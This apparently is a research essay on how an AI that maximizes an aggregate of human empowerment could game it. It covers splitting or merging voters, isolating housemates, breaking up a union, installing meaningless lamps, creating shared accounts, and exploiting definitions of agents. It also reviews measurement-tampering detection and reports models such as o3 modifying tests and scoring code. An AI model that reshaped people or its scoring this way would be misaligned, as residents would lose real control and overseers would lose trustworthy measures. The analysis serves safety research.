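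Park and Ju (2016) showed that when people can cooperate only through a network, all three conditions can hold if and only if the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two people. Suppose Ana and Cara both talk to Ben but not to each other. Then Ana and Cara can't form a majority without him, so the equation a + c = 1 no longer applies. The two remaining equations and the fixed total give Ben a credit of 1 and the others 0. Relying on this result would be risky if the AI can influence who talks to whom, because it could give Ben all the credit by ending Ana and Cara's friendship.

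### When one voter becomes two

Splitting is merging in reverse, and whether it increases a voter's power can depend on something as small as the quota. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three voters who have two votes each. One of them splits into two voters with one vote each, who could be false identities of the same person. Before the split, the voter's index was 1/3 in every case. The table shows the combined index of the two halves afterward.

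| Votes needed, out of 6 | Shapley–Shubik after the split | Banzhaf share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ½ | ½ |
| 5 | 1/6 | ¼ |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a proposal needs all six votes, every voter has a veto, so all have the same power however many votes they hold. The voter who splits in two then holds two of four vetoes instead of one of three. Aziz and Paterson point out that splitting always increases a voter's share of power under unanimity, but everyone else has the same incentive. If they all split in the same way, each has the same share as before. When five votes are enough, each half matters less because the other voters need only one of them.

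Aziz and colleagues also proved limits on these effects. When one of n voters splits in two, its Shapley–Shubik index can rise by at most a factor of 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, and can fall by as much as a factor of (n + 1)/2. With ten voters, the largest possible gain is a factor of 1.82 and the largest possible loss is a factor of 5.5. The voter's Banzhaf share can at most double, and can fall by at most a factor of n. The same split can lower one index and raise the other. If one voter has two votes, four voters have one each and a proposal needs five, splitting the larger voter lowers its Shapley–Shubik index from 0.40 to 0.33 but raises its Banzhaf share from 0.29 to 0.33.

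Manipulating such a vote therefore requires working out whether a merger or split would help, which can be hard. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2018) showed that, for the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf index as a probability, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. For the Banzhaf probability, deciding whether a merger pays is this hard even when only three voters of equal weight want to merge. Lehrer's property guarantees that two voters who merge neither gain nor lose under this measure.

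This difficulty, which Aziz and Paterson regard as a barrier to manipulation, would do little to stop an AI that serves a household or a small firm. The proofs concern the hardest cases as the number of voters and the size of their weights grow, and Aziz and colleagues give efficient methods for cases where the weights are small. With three housemates, the AI would need to check only a few groups. It could also find an advantageous change by trial and error, even if it couldn't solve the problem in general.

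Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, observe that when one voter is split into two, the halves may keep voting together and so have the same influence on decisions as before. The split can still change how much they can get in return for their support, such as a share of a budget. As far as decisions are concerned, though, the voter has been relabelled and the vote has not been restructured. An AI that treated a voting power index as a measure of control would therefore record a gain even though nobody had more control over decisions.

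Businesses sometimes split in this way. Gafni and colleagues mention flight search engines and web hosting services that present themselves as several smaller companies, even though each brand costs money to advertise and maintain. They cite these cases only as illustrations and don't measure what the companies gain, but the examples suggest that splitting can be worth paying for when the outcome depends on the number of names.

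### Splitting groups to raise measured control

An AI that maximizes control could gain by counting a group as several units if the aggregate favours many small units over one large one, as the sum of square roots does, or if the AI counts the same control more than once. Besides changing how it counts the group, the AI can change the group itself.

The simplest change is to duplicate control, as the extractor fan's second switch did. Suppose ten people share a hall with one light, and the AI gives each person a switch. If it again assumes that nobody else touches a switch, the plain sum is 10 bits for a light with only two states. The extra switches are convenient because anyone alone in the hall can use the light. But if all ten use their switches at once without seeing what the others do, none of them has any control over the light.

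Isolating people can also raise the score. When Ana and Ben each had a dial for the living-room temperature and neither knew the other's setting, their empowerment added up to 0.81 bits. If the AI moved them to separate rooms with a dial each, and the weather varied as before, each would control their own temperature and have 1 bit of empowerment, for a total of 2 bits. The calculation would not include the loss of each other's company unless the AI's model contained an outcome they could reach only together.

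The AI might also have a reason to break up a union. Suppose ten workers each have 1 bit of control over their own affairs, and together they control 1 more bit, whether a strike takes place. Counted as one agent, the union has 11 bits, and an AI that maximizes the sum of square roots gives it a score of √11, or about 3.32. If the AI stops the workers from coordinating, so that its model counts them as ten agents, they have only 10 bits in total, but the score rises to 10. With P, the AI would instead have a reason to form unions, including ones in which nine workers do whatever the tenth decides.

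A fixed list of people doesn't fully protect the union. If the strike needs all ten workers and the AI assumes that each of the other nine is equally likely to join or not, one worker's decision matters in only one case in 512. That worker's empowerment over the strike is about 0.001 bits, so an AI that adds up individuals would count almost no loss if the strike became impossible. If the AI assumes that the other nine will join, each worker has a full bit, and the AI would count a loss of ten bits when the group shares only one. Heitzig and Potham's alternative of measuring the power of every possible group would include the strike directly. But the AI would then have to decide what counts as a goal of the group, which is difficult when the members disagree.

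### Pendulums, flocks and lattices

The experimental evidence here is also indirect. Some simulations show how groups behave when their members maximize empowerment, and how empowerment varies with the strength of the ties between members.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* begins with two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each can turn only its own hinge and maximizes its control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright, and both had high empowerment, though generally less than in pairs where one dominated. In another experiment, one pendulum maximized the other's empowerment instead of its own. The helped pendulum could stand upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone.

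The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. When the agents followed only that tendency, the flock lined up in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily because the pull of the group gave each agent less control over its own heading. When every agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock divided into two streams moving in opposite directions, although no agent had the goal of dividing it. Average empowerment stayed much higher than in the first case.

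In a variation with 100 agents, the researchers chose one as leader and had all the others maximize the leader's empowerment, which rose. The other agents lined up with one another while the leader moved against them, and the paper describes the group as sacrificing its own freedom of direction. Of these results, this is the closest to an AI that serves one unit by reorganizing everyone else. But the simulated followers pursued the objective themselves, with no outside AI steering them. People might resist if an AI steered them into the same arrangement.

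Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, found the opposite result about alignment in a model from physics. The model is a square lattice in which each site points up or down and tends to match its four neighbours. They treated each site as an agent that can flip or stay as it is, and that senses only how well it matches its neighbours. Average empowerment was highest when sites were strongly coupled and nearly all pointed the same way.

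This happens because a site senses only how well it matches its neighbours. If they are evenly split, two up and two down, a flip doesn't change the match, and the site's empowerment is 0 bits. In every other arrangement, a flip changes the match, and the site's empowerment is 1 bit. With no coupling, the four neighbours are evenly split in 6 of 16 equally likely arrangements, so the average empowerment is 0.625 bits. As the coupling grows, even splits become rare and the average approaches 1 bit.

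However, stronger coupling makes those sites less likely to depart from their neighbours, so they almost never flip, even though flipping is the one action that would make a difference. Channel capacity doesn't reflect this because it allows any way of choosing actions, and Chen and Prokopenko stress that it assumes an agent free to act. Effective empowerment, which is calculated from how agents actually behave, would approach zero in the same lattice. Measured by capacity, a person in a crowd that agrees about everything has great power to stand out, even if pressure to conform means they never do.

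The flock and the lattice differ mainly in what counts as an outcome. An agent in the flock has control if it can hold its own heading, and its neighbours' pull makes that harder. A site in the lattice has control if flipping it changes how well it matches its neighbours, which is most reliable when those neighbours agree with one another. An AI that could adjust how closely people follow one another would therefore have a reason to loosen their ties under the first measure and tighten them under the second.

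## Changing the units compared with tampering with the measurement

An AI that loosened or tightened the ties between people would change something real, and accurate sensors would record the change. A better-known worry is that an AI might tamper with the sensors so that they give false readings. Researchers have developed ways to detect and discourage tampering, but methods for catching false readings may not catch an AI that changes the units while the readings stay true.

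### What counts as tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that subverts several measurements at once, so that they indicate a good outcome that hasn't happened. In one example, a short computer program, a robber and a protector act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three checks then test for the diamond by its shine, its hardness and the vault's printed list of contents. Suppose the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and somebody has altered the other two checks. All three checks then still indicate a diamond, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

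Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An AI can change the function that calculates its reward, for instance by rewriting the program, or it can change the information that reaches the function. A self-driving car would do the second if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Both differ from what researchers call gaming, where the AI finds a situation that the designers' formula overvalues.

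Some of today's models tamper with their tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that raised their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code", among other methods. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain that plan.

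A year later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but it considers neither figure robust. METR's definition of cheating is broader than tampering because it includes any use of bugs or forbidden strategies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews this and other recent evidence and concludes that no known remedy is robust to rapidly growing capabilities. These cases show that AI systems will interfere with a measurement when that raises a score, although none of these models was trying to maximize human control.

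### Four ways to raise one town's score

Suppose an AI runs the services of a town with 1,024 residents. Over three days, each resident can obtain one of four things: a bus pass, a garden plot, a doctor's appointment or a school place. They can apply on any of the three days or not at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, or log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits of empowerment. The AI maximizes P at ξ = 1, with empowerment as the measure of each unit's control. For n units with I bits each, P is I − log₂ n. With each resident counted as one unit, P starts at 3.70 − 10 = −6.30.

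The AI could raise P by offering residents more services. The table shows four other ways to raise it.

| What the AI does | Effect on residents | Units counted | Bits per unit | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1,024 people | 3.70 | −6.30 |
| Falsifies its records to show eight services | None | 1,024 people | 4.64 | −5.36 |
| Regroups the residents in its own model | None | 256 households | 14.80 | 6.80 |
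| Blocks every service and gives each resident seven lamps | All lose the services | 1,024 people | 9 | −1 |
| Lets one member of each household make everyone's applications | Three in four lose their say | 256 households | 14.80 | 6.80 |

The gain from false records is arbitrary because the AI could enter any number of services in them. The lamps hang outside each front door, and each day a resident can switch one of them on or off or leave them alone. That gives eight choices a day and 512 possible sequences over three days, or 9 bits.

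Regrouping the residents into four-member households in the model quadruples the bits per unit and divides the number of units by four, assuming that one resident's application never interferes with another's. To match the resulting score without regrouping, each of the 1,024 people would need about 114,000 possible courses of events instead of 13.

P is also 6.80 if one member of each household gets a shared account and uses it to apply for all four members. The account holders gain control over their relatives' services, and the other 768 residents have no control over services. If the AI had to score every resident, P would stay at −6.30 after regrouping but fall to −9.58 after the switch to shared accounts.

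### High scores from accurate readings

The lamps are a town version of the switchboard that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed, which scored 9 bits while real assistance scored 3.70. The AI can observe the lamps perfectly and calculate their capacity correctly. The mistake is using capacity as a proxy for the control that people want.

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' general formula, a switchboard with m switches gives T log₂(m + 1) bits over T steps, while real assistance with N goals gives log₂(NT + 1). The error grows quickly because the first expression increases in proportion to time and the second only logarithmically. Over 30 days, the lamps would give each resident 90 bits, while the four services would give 6.92.

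Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the four services work and residents are equally likely to want each one, watching what a resident obtains reveals 2 bits. If the AI blocks the services, an observer learns nothing this way, because residents get none of them, whichever one they want. Residents could use the lamps to signal what they wanted, but that would reveal at most 2 bits.

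Goal revelation can also mislead. Suppose the AI rewires the application system so that asking for a bus pass produces a garden plot, asking for a garden plot produces a doctor's appointment, and so on. An observer who knew the new wiring could still work out what each resident wanted, so revelation stays at 2 bits and empowerment at 3.70 bits, although nobody gets what they applied for. The proof assumes that people keep behaving as before, but real residents would probably learn to apply for whatever now produces what they want. Until they did, only a measure of goal attainment would show the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal-attainment power guarantees a minimum level of revelation and that revelation cannot exceed empowerment, but neither high empowerment nor high revelation guarantees that people can attain their goals.

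Those cases are built so that the measures give different results. To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8 per cent of them. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. On average, the state with the most revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment, so even when the two measures had different top states, the one with the most revelation usually ranked high for empowerment.

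That result probably makes empowerment look better than it is. Every outcome in the simulation was also a possible goal, so the environments contained nothing like the lamps. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with 12 actions and eight outcomes, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Switching to goal-attainment power would remove the AI's reason to install the lamps, as long as nobody lists lamp patterns as goals. If the AI's list included every pattern, a resident could reach 64 of them within three days by changing at most three lamps, which gives 6 bits of goal-attainment power, ignoring the discount for delay. The four services plus the pattern already showing would give only log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the AI would choose the lamps again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximizing goal attainment can game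 the choice of goals, and say they examine this in a companion manuscript.

### Noticing the change and reversing it

The four changes also differ in how easily anyone could detect or reverse them.

| Change | Are the readings true? | Would better sensors help? | Would residents notice? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False records | No | Yes | Only if they saw the records | Yes, apart from decisions already based on them |
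| Regrouping in the model | Yes, though the grouping is open to dispute | Rarely | No | Yes, by changing the model back |
| Lamps | Yes | No | At once | Yes, apart from services already missed |
| Shared accounts | Yes | No | Yes, but some might approve | Often only slowly |

Better sensors help against false records because an AI that falsifies them has to make all the evidence agree. If the town's files list eight services but the bus company's ticket machines and the clinic's diary show only the usual four, someone can notice the contradiction. Roger and colleagues used such contradictions to train one of their detectors, which learned the signs of tampering from cases where some measurements had been fooled and others hadn't. Several of their methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none did on a more realistic set, where the task was to judge whether computer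 code worked. The tests also used fixed examples, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

An AI may have its own reason to keep the records accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that when an AI and its reward function share the same observations, falsifying the function's input also deprives the AI of information. The town's AI couldn't schedule buses well with false records unless it kept an accurate copy. But it loses no information by setting up shared accounts.

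More sensors can't reveal a fault in readings that are already correct. A better camera outside each front door would confirm that the resident could produce all the lamp patterns, and would raise the score if the old camera had confused some of them. Extra sensors could also confirm that each household had one account and that its holder made all the applications. They might correct the grouping in the AI's model if it was based on a mistake about who lived where, but no sensor directly measures whether four people count as one unit.

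Residents would notice the lamps first, because every application would fail. With shared accounts, three members of each household would need somebody else to apply for them, but some would be glad to avoid the paperwork. They would also see only their own household, so they wouldn't see that 768 people across the town had lost control in the same way. Nobody outside the AI's control room would notice a regrouping in the model, because it changes nothing in the town. An auditor could find it by comparing the lists of units from before and after.

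The same auditor could reverse the regrouping in minutes. The council could also restore the files from a backup, although it might already have closed an office because the false records showed plenty of services. Reversing shared accounts would mean changing people's habits and relationships. Some account holders might want to keep their position, and some of their relatives might no longer know how to apply. The AI would lose its gain in P if people reversed any of these changes, so it would have a reason to resist.

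### When relabelling becomes tampering

Regrouping inside the model is more like tampering than like building shared accounts, because it raises the score without changing the town, as false records do. But unlike a false record, the description "256 households" may be accurate.

That difference matters for detection. In the diamond example, the diamond is either in the vault or not, and Roger and colleagues can use that fact to check their detectors. Whether a resident can get a bus pass is also a matter of fact. But whether she and her family are one unit may depend on what the designers wanted to count, and if they never decided, an auditor has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

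Everitt and colleagues face a similar problem in defining tampering, because a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, and that isn't tampering. They say that an AI tampers with its inputs when it changes the relationship between its observations and the relevant facts beyond the range the designers intended. If tampering with units is defined the same way, the designers have to say which regroupings they intend. They might want the model to merge two people into one unit when they marry, but not when they only share an account.

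Everitt and colleagues analyse one remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, that bases the reward on the AI's beliefs instead of its raw observations. An AI would then gain nothing by falsifying the town's records, because it would know they were false. Heitzig and Potham's objective has some of this protection, because the AI calculates human power from its own model of the world. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the AI's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues imagine one model that represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another that represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the other.

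A change in the units could cause the same problem. Suppose the town's scoring program reads one entry per unit, and a model update replaces the entries for people with entries for households. P would jump from −6.30 to 6.80 because of a measurement fault, even if the AI had never tampered with anything to raise it.

Everitt and colleagues show that an AI has no reason to change its model if it judges all future situations with its current model, assuming that its reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the AI's actions. Such an AI wouldn't rewrite its rule for grouping residents. But if the rule already counts people who share an account as one unit, the AI could merge residents into one unit without changing the rule, by creating shared accounts for them.

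The AI could create such an account without taking anything from anyone, by putting four people's names on it and letting each of them apply exactly as before. P would still rise to 6.80, and the model would accurately show that the account existed. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI puts a picture in front of its own camera. The camera correctly shows what is in front of it, yet most people would call this tampering, because the image no longer shows what the designers wanted to know. Similarly, the shared account would no longer indicate that four people acted together.

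Accounts controlled by one member are different, because those four people's applications actually go through one person. If the designers chose to count a group that acts through one person as one agent, the model has counted correctly, so an audit of its accuracy would find no error. Scoring each resident separately would reveal the harm, with P at −9.58, and wouldn't penalize restructuring that helps everyone involved, such as Ana and Ben's shared calendar.

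### Whether all four are one problem

All four changes exploit the difference between what the AI maximizes and what its designers wanted, so one could object that they are a single problem that a better objective would solve. The literature on tampering gives this view some support. Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe tampering with inputs as a type of gaming. An AI that cared about the residents' control in the way its designers intended would gain nothing from false records, convenient groupings, lamps or shared accounts.

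The objection is right about the cause, but nobody knows how to write that objective. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even if designers prevent tampering, they still have to specify a good reward. Designers therefore have to choose partial remedies, each of which works against only some of the changes.

If the town council protected its records and added independent sensors, false records would be harder to produce, but the AI could still install the lamps. If the council replaced empowerment with goal-attainment power and counted only the four services as goals, the lamps would no longer raise P. Regrouping still would, from −8 to 0, because each household would have 8 bits and each resident only 2. A fixed list of residents would remove the gain from regrouping and turn the gain from one-person accounts into a loss, but it would not remove the gains from false records or lamps.

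A well-protected measurement can still mislead. The engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 AI models 26 long tasks, such as designing an aircraft. A separate program, which the models couldn't reach while they worked, scored a frozen copy of each finished solution. Cheating changed the score in only eight of 2,912 trials, but the models scored an average of 18 points lower on conditions they hadn't seen than on the cases they could test. Much of that gap may be an ordinary failure to generalize rather than gaming, but more protection for the scoring program wouldn't close it in either case.

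Treating the failures separately also helps in choosing what to monitor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using a deployed system's logs to track how often people attain the goals they pursue and how many goals, intended or not, each course of events satisfies. They calculate a lower limit on goal revelation from these two figures. With four services and one delivered per application, the limit is 2 bits if residents always get the right service and 0 if they get one at random. It is 0.42 bits if they always get a wrong one, so the council would need to watch the success rate as well as the limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want people to use these figures only for monitoring, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement".

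In the town, this monitor would detect the lamps on the first day, when the success rate fell to zero. It could miss the shared accounts, because the account holders' applications would still succeed and the log would no longer record the other 768 residents as having wanted anything.

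## Definitions that find units in the structure of the world

A log of applications covers only the people whom somebody has decided to count. Designers could list those people by name, or give the AI a definition of a unit and let it look for units in its data. A definition could cover newcomers, as well as families, firms and other groups that aren't on any register. But an AI that maximizes human empowerment would have a reason to change which units the definition picks out, so it matters how much effort that would take. Nobody has measured this, so estimates have to come from the definitions themselves.

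### When two people's choices match

Suppose the assistant in Ana and Ben's flat watches whether each of them turns on their bedroom heater in the evening. Each heater is on about half the time, and the two usually match because both housemates go by the weather. The assistant counts two people as one unit when the mutual information between their choices exceeds 0.9 bits. If they differ on a fraction p of evenings, the mutual information is

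1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty about Ben's choice that remains for somebody who knows Ana's. If they differ on 5 per cent of evenings, the mutual information is 0.71 bits and the assistant counts two people. If they differ on 1 per cent, it is 0.92 bits and the assistant counts one household. The count changes at about 1.3 per cent.

The assistant could reduce the housemates' disagreement from 5 to 1 per cent by sending both of them the same heating suggestion every evening. At 5 per cent, each housemate departs from the weather about once in 39 evenings, assuming they do so independently. At 1 per cent, each departs from the suggestion about once in 200. Both can still ignore the suggestion, so neither has lost any options, but P at ξ = 1 rises from 0 to 2.

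The household gets the full 2 bits because capacity depends on what people could do. Ana and Ben could still set the heaters in any of four combinations, although they would almost never use two of those combinations. The household's effective empowerment, which depends on actual behaviour, would be 1.08 bits. P would still rise under that measure, from 0 to 1.08.

The rule gives odd results even when the assistant does nothing to influence Ana and Ben. If Ben always did the opposite of Ana, the mutual information would be 1 bit and the assistant would merge them. In a cold January, when both turn on their heaters nine evenings in ten and never differ, the mutual information would be only 0.47 bits and the assistant would separate them. Housemates who differ 5 per cent of the time will match on all 30 evenings in about one month in five, so an assistant that could choose which month to look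 at might merge them without sending any suggestions.

One repair is to ignore any matching that comes from a shared cause. If you already know the evening's suggestion, learning Ana's choice doesn't help you predict Ben's, so the remaining mutual information is zero. To make the two count as one agent, the assistant would then have to get one housemate to follow the other, which is probably harder than sending both the same message. The repair works only if the model contains every shared cause, including the assistant's own suggestions.

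Membership could also be graded. If m is the mutual information in bits, the assistant could score the flat as (1 − m) times P for two people, plus m times P for the household.

| Evenings on which they differ | Mutual information (bits) | Score with a sharp threshold | Score with graded membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0 | 1.43 |
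| 2% | 0.86 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Grading makes the score less fragile. One extra disagreement in 100 evenings can lower the score by 2 with the threshold, but only by about 0.12 with grading. However, the total reward for complete conformity is the same, and the AI gains from every step towards it. Reducing disagreement from 20 to 10 per cent, for example, would earn the AI 0.5 with grading but nothing with the threshold.

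### Markov blankets

A more ambitious approach looks for boundaries in the way influence travels. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside from what is outside. To somebody who knows the state of the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from statistics. Supporters of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how things persist, use it to describe the boundaries of cells, brains and organisms. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) divides the blanket into a sensory part, through which the world affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the world. Ben's thoughts are inside, and his senses and muscles form the blanket.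 Someone with a complete record of what Ben sensed and did would learn nothing more about Ana's heater from his thoughts.

That boundary looks hard to move, because an AI can affect Ben's thoughts only through his senses unless it has a direct connection to his brain. But the flat also has a blanket, which consists of its doors, windows, wires and phone signals, and Ben has further blankets inside him. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe such nesting mathematically, as particles within particles. A chapter in *Philosophy and Predictive Processing* concludes that in living things the Markov property "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". So an AI that preferred to count households could use the flat's blanket without moving Ben's.

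Critics doubt that the mathematics can settle where a thing's boundary lies. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They accept Pearl blankets as useful tools but argue that Friston blankets need philosophical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) adds that two published conditions for a blanket are independent, so a system could meet either one without the other.

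Defenders reply that blankets are very common. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) says they are rare only in small systems, and *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as a system gains dimensions, provided that "soft" blankets, which leak a little, also count. This defence makes blankets less useful for choosing units, because if nearly every large grouping has one, the AI can't use them to decide which groupings to count. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because anyone who wants to work out what their own actions cause has to represent their own boundary.

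People also move around, and their boundaries move with them. The online essay *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that no fixed set of places and times can enclose a person whose path depends on events. A reader replied that the blanket could be any quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent, not only a fixed part of the model. The essay's author conceded that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and gave the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is, as an example of such a quantity. This example doesn't explain how the AI would find the skin. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* proposes approximate, directed and moving blankets for use in AI safety.

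Another reader of the essay worried more about persuasion than about bodily boundaries, and expected a misaligned superintelligence to act through people it had influenced. This reader wanted a map of "who is on what team" that would show one team growing. Such a map might be a good way to detect that influence, but using it to define who counts as one agent would reward an AI for persuading people to join one team.

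### Individuals that carry information forward

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. An ant colony can be an individual in this sense because it persists while its ants die, even though it has no skin. On this account, individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once, so each ant can be an individual too.

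Let S be the state of the candidate individual, E the state of its environment, and n the time step. The paper defines three main quantities:

- Organismal individuality is I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), the information that the system's present state gives about its next one.
- Colonial individuality is I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), the information that the system's present state adds for somebody who already knows the environment.
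- Environmental determination is I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), the information that the environment adds for somebody who already knows the system.

To find individuals, one would compare different divisions of the world into system and environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions, or 1,022 for ten variables. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that their organismal and colonial measures never fall when the system grows, which is a major difficulty here. They suggest adding a penalty for size but don't choose one.

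What counts as a unit depends on the penalty subtracted from the score. Suppose Ana repeats last night's heater setting with 95 per cent probability, and Ben does the same independently of her. Each has 0.71 bits of organismal individuality, and together they have 1.43. A fixed penalty per person can't draw the boundary around just one of them. If the penalty is below 0.71 bits, adding Ben raises the score, and so does adding every similar neighbour. If it is above 0.71 bits, Ana's own score is negative.

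A penalty that grows faster than the number of people can keep the boundary around one person. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 bits times the square of that number. Ana then scores 0.41 alone and the household scores 0.23, so the AI counts each person as a separate agent. But if both housemates start repeating themselves 99 per cent of the time, Ana scores 0.62 alone and the household scores 0.64. The AI could therefore merge them into one agent by making each of their lives more routine, even with no connection between them.

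*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter reading of the theory. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything would make it less predictable. This rules out merging people only because they have similar habits, but a rota could satisfy it. If two housemates each did tonight whatever the other did last night, the pair's last evening would fully determine their next one, even though Ana's alone could reveal nothing about hers. Adding an erratic neighbour would make the group less predictable, so the individual would include only the housemates.

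These measurements can change quickly in living cells. *Community First Theory*, a study of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, found that 97 per cent of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings in the early phase. By the middle phase, when the colony had eight cells, the futures of 27 per cent depended almost entirely on their own states. Coupling partly returned before the next division. Any method that used such measurements to identify units would have changed its list of units during a single experiment, even though nobody was trying to influence the result.

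Mergers also cause many formal definitions to fail. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found that most candidate definitions had trouble when entities collided, appeared or disappeared, because they involved identifying structures at one moment and then matching them with structures at the next. He proposed looking for patterns across time in which every part makes every other part more probable. His examples of things with this property include soap bubbles, so the property alone can't identify agents.

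### Agents that adapt to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by experiment instead of observation. It defines them as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change shape for a wider pipe. A thermostat alone isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't adapt to a heater that started cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater.

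The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter moves the cheese, lets the mouse learn about the change and checks whether it now goes left. The experimenter also cuts the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Repeating these tests for every variable shows which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. The method then assigns decisions to the same agent if they are linked through shared outcomes.

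The heating suggestions don't work under this method. Ana's and Ben's behaviour may match on 99 per cent of evenings, but if somebody rewired Ben's heater to cool his room and told him so, he would change his behaviour and Ana wouldn't. As long as they care about separate outcomes, the method counts them as two agents.

A single shared outcome is enough to reverse that result. When Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a person and a robot that both want the person's preferences satisfied, it wrongly identifies them as one agent. They hope to correct this in later work. A joint heating bill could likewise merge Ana and Ben into one agent. If both care about the bill and so adjust their heaters when the price changes, the bill links their decisions, even though each also cares about the warmth of their own room. A joint bill is easy to set up, and most housemates would consider it ordinary.

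The method would also split one person, Ana, into two agents if her decisions at work and at home served entirely separate outcomes. Kenton and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, because their experiments could not distinguish such a person from two agents acting independently.

The method could even fail to detect Ben as an agent. In a model that contains only the heaters, Ben's switch affects nothing once the central controller is on Ana's phone. He then has no reason to adapt how he uses the switch, so the method doesn't identify his use of it as a decision. An AI that counted only the agents it found would give the flat a P of 3 instead of −0.17.

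The results depend on which variables the model includes and how finely it divides them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser model, which they also consider accurate, contains one.

They found a related gap in Everitt and colleagues' plan to reward a recommender system for predicted clicks. If developers train the click-predicting model on past users' behaviour, the recommender's policy can still depend on how its recommendations change people. Similarly, a unit-finder trained on people whom the AI had already influenced might let the AI's actions affect its score again.

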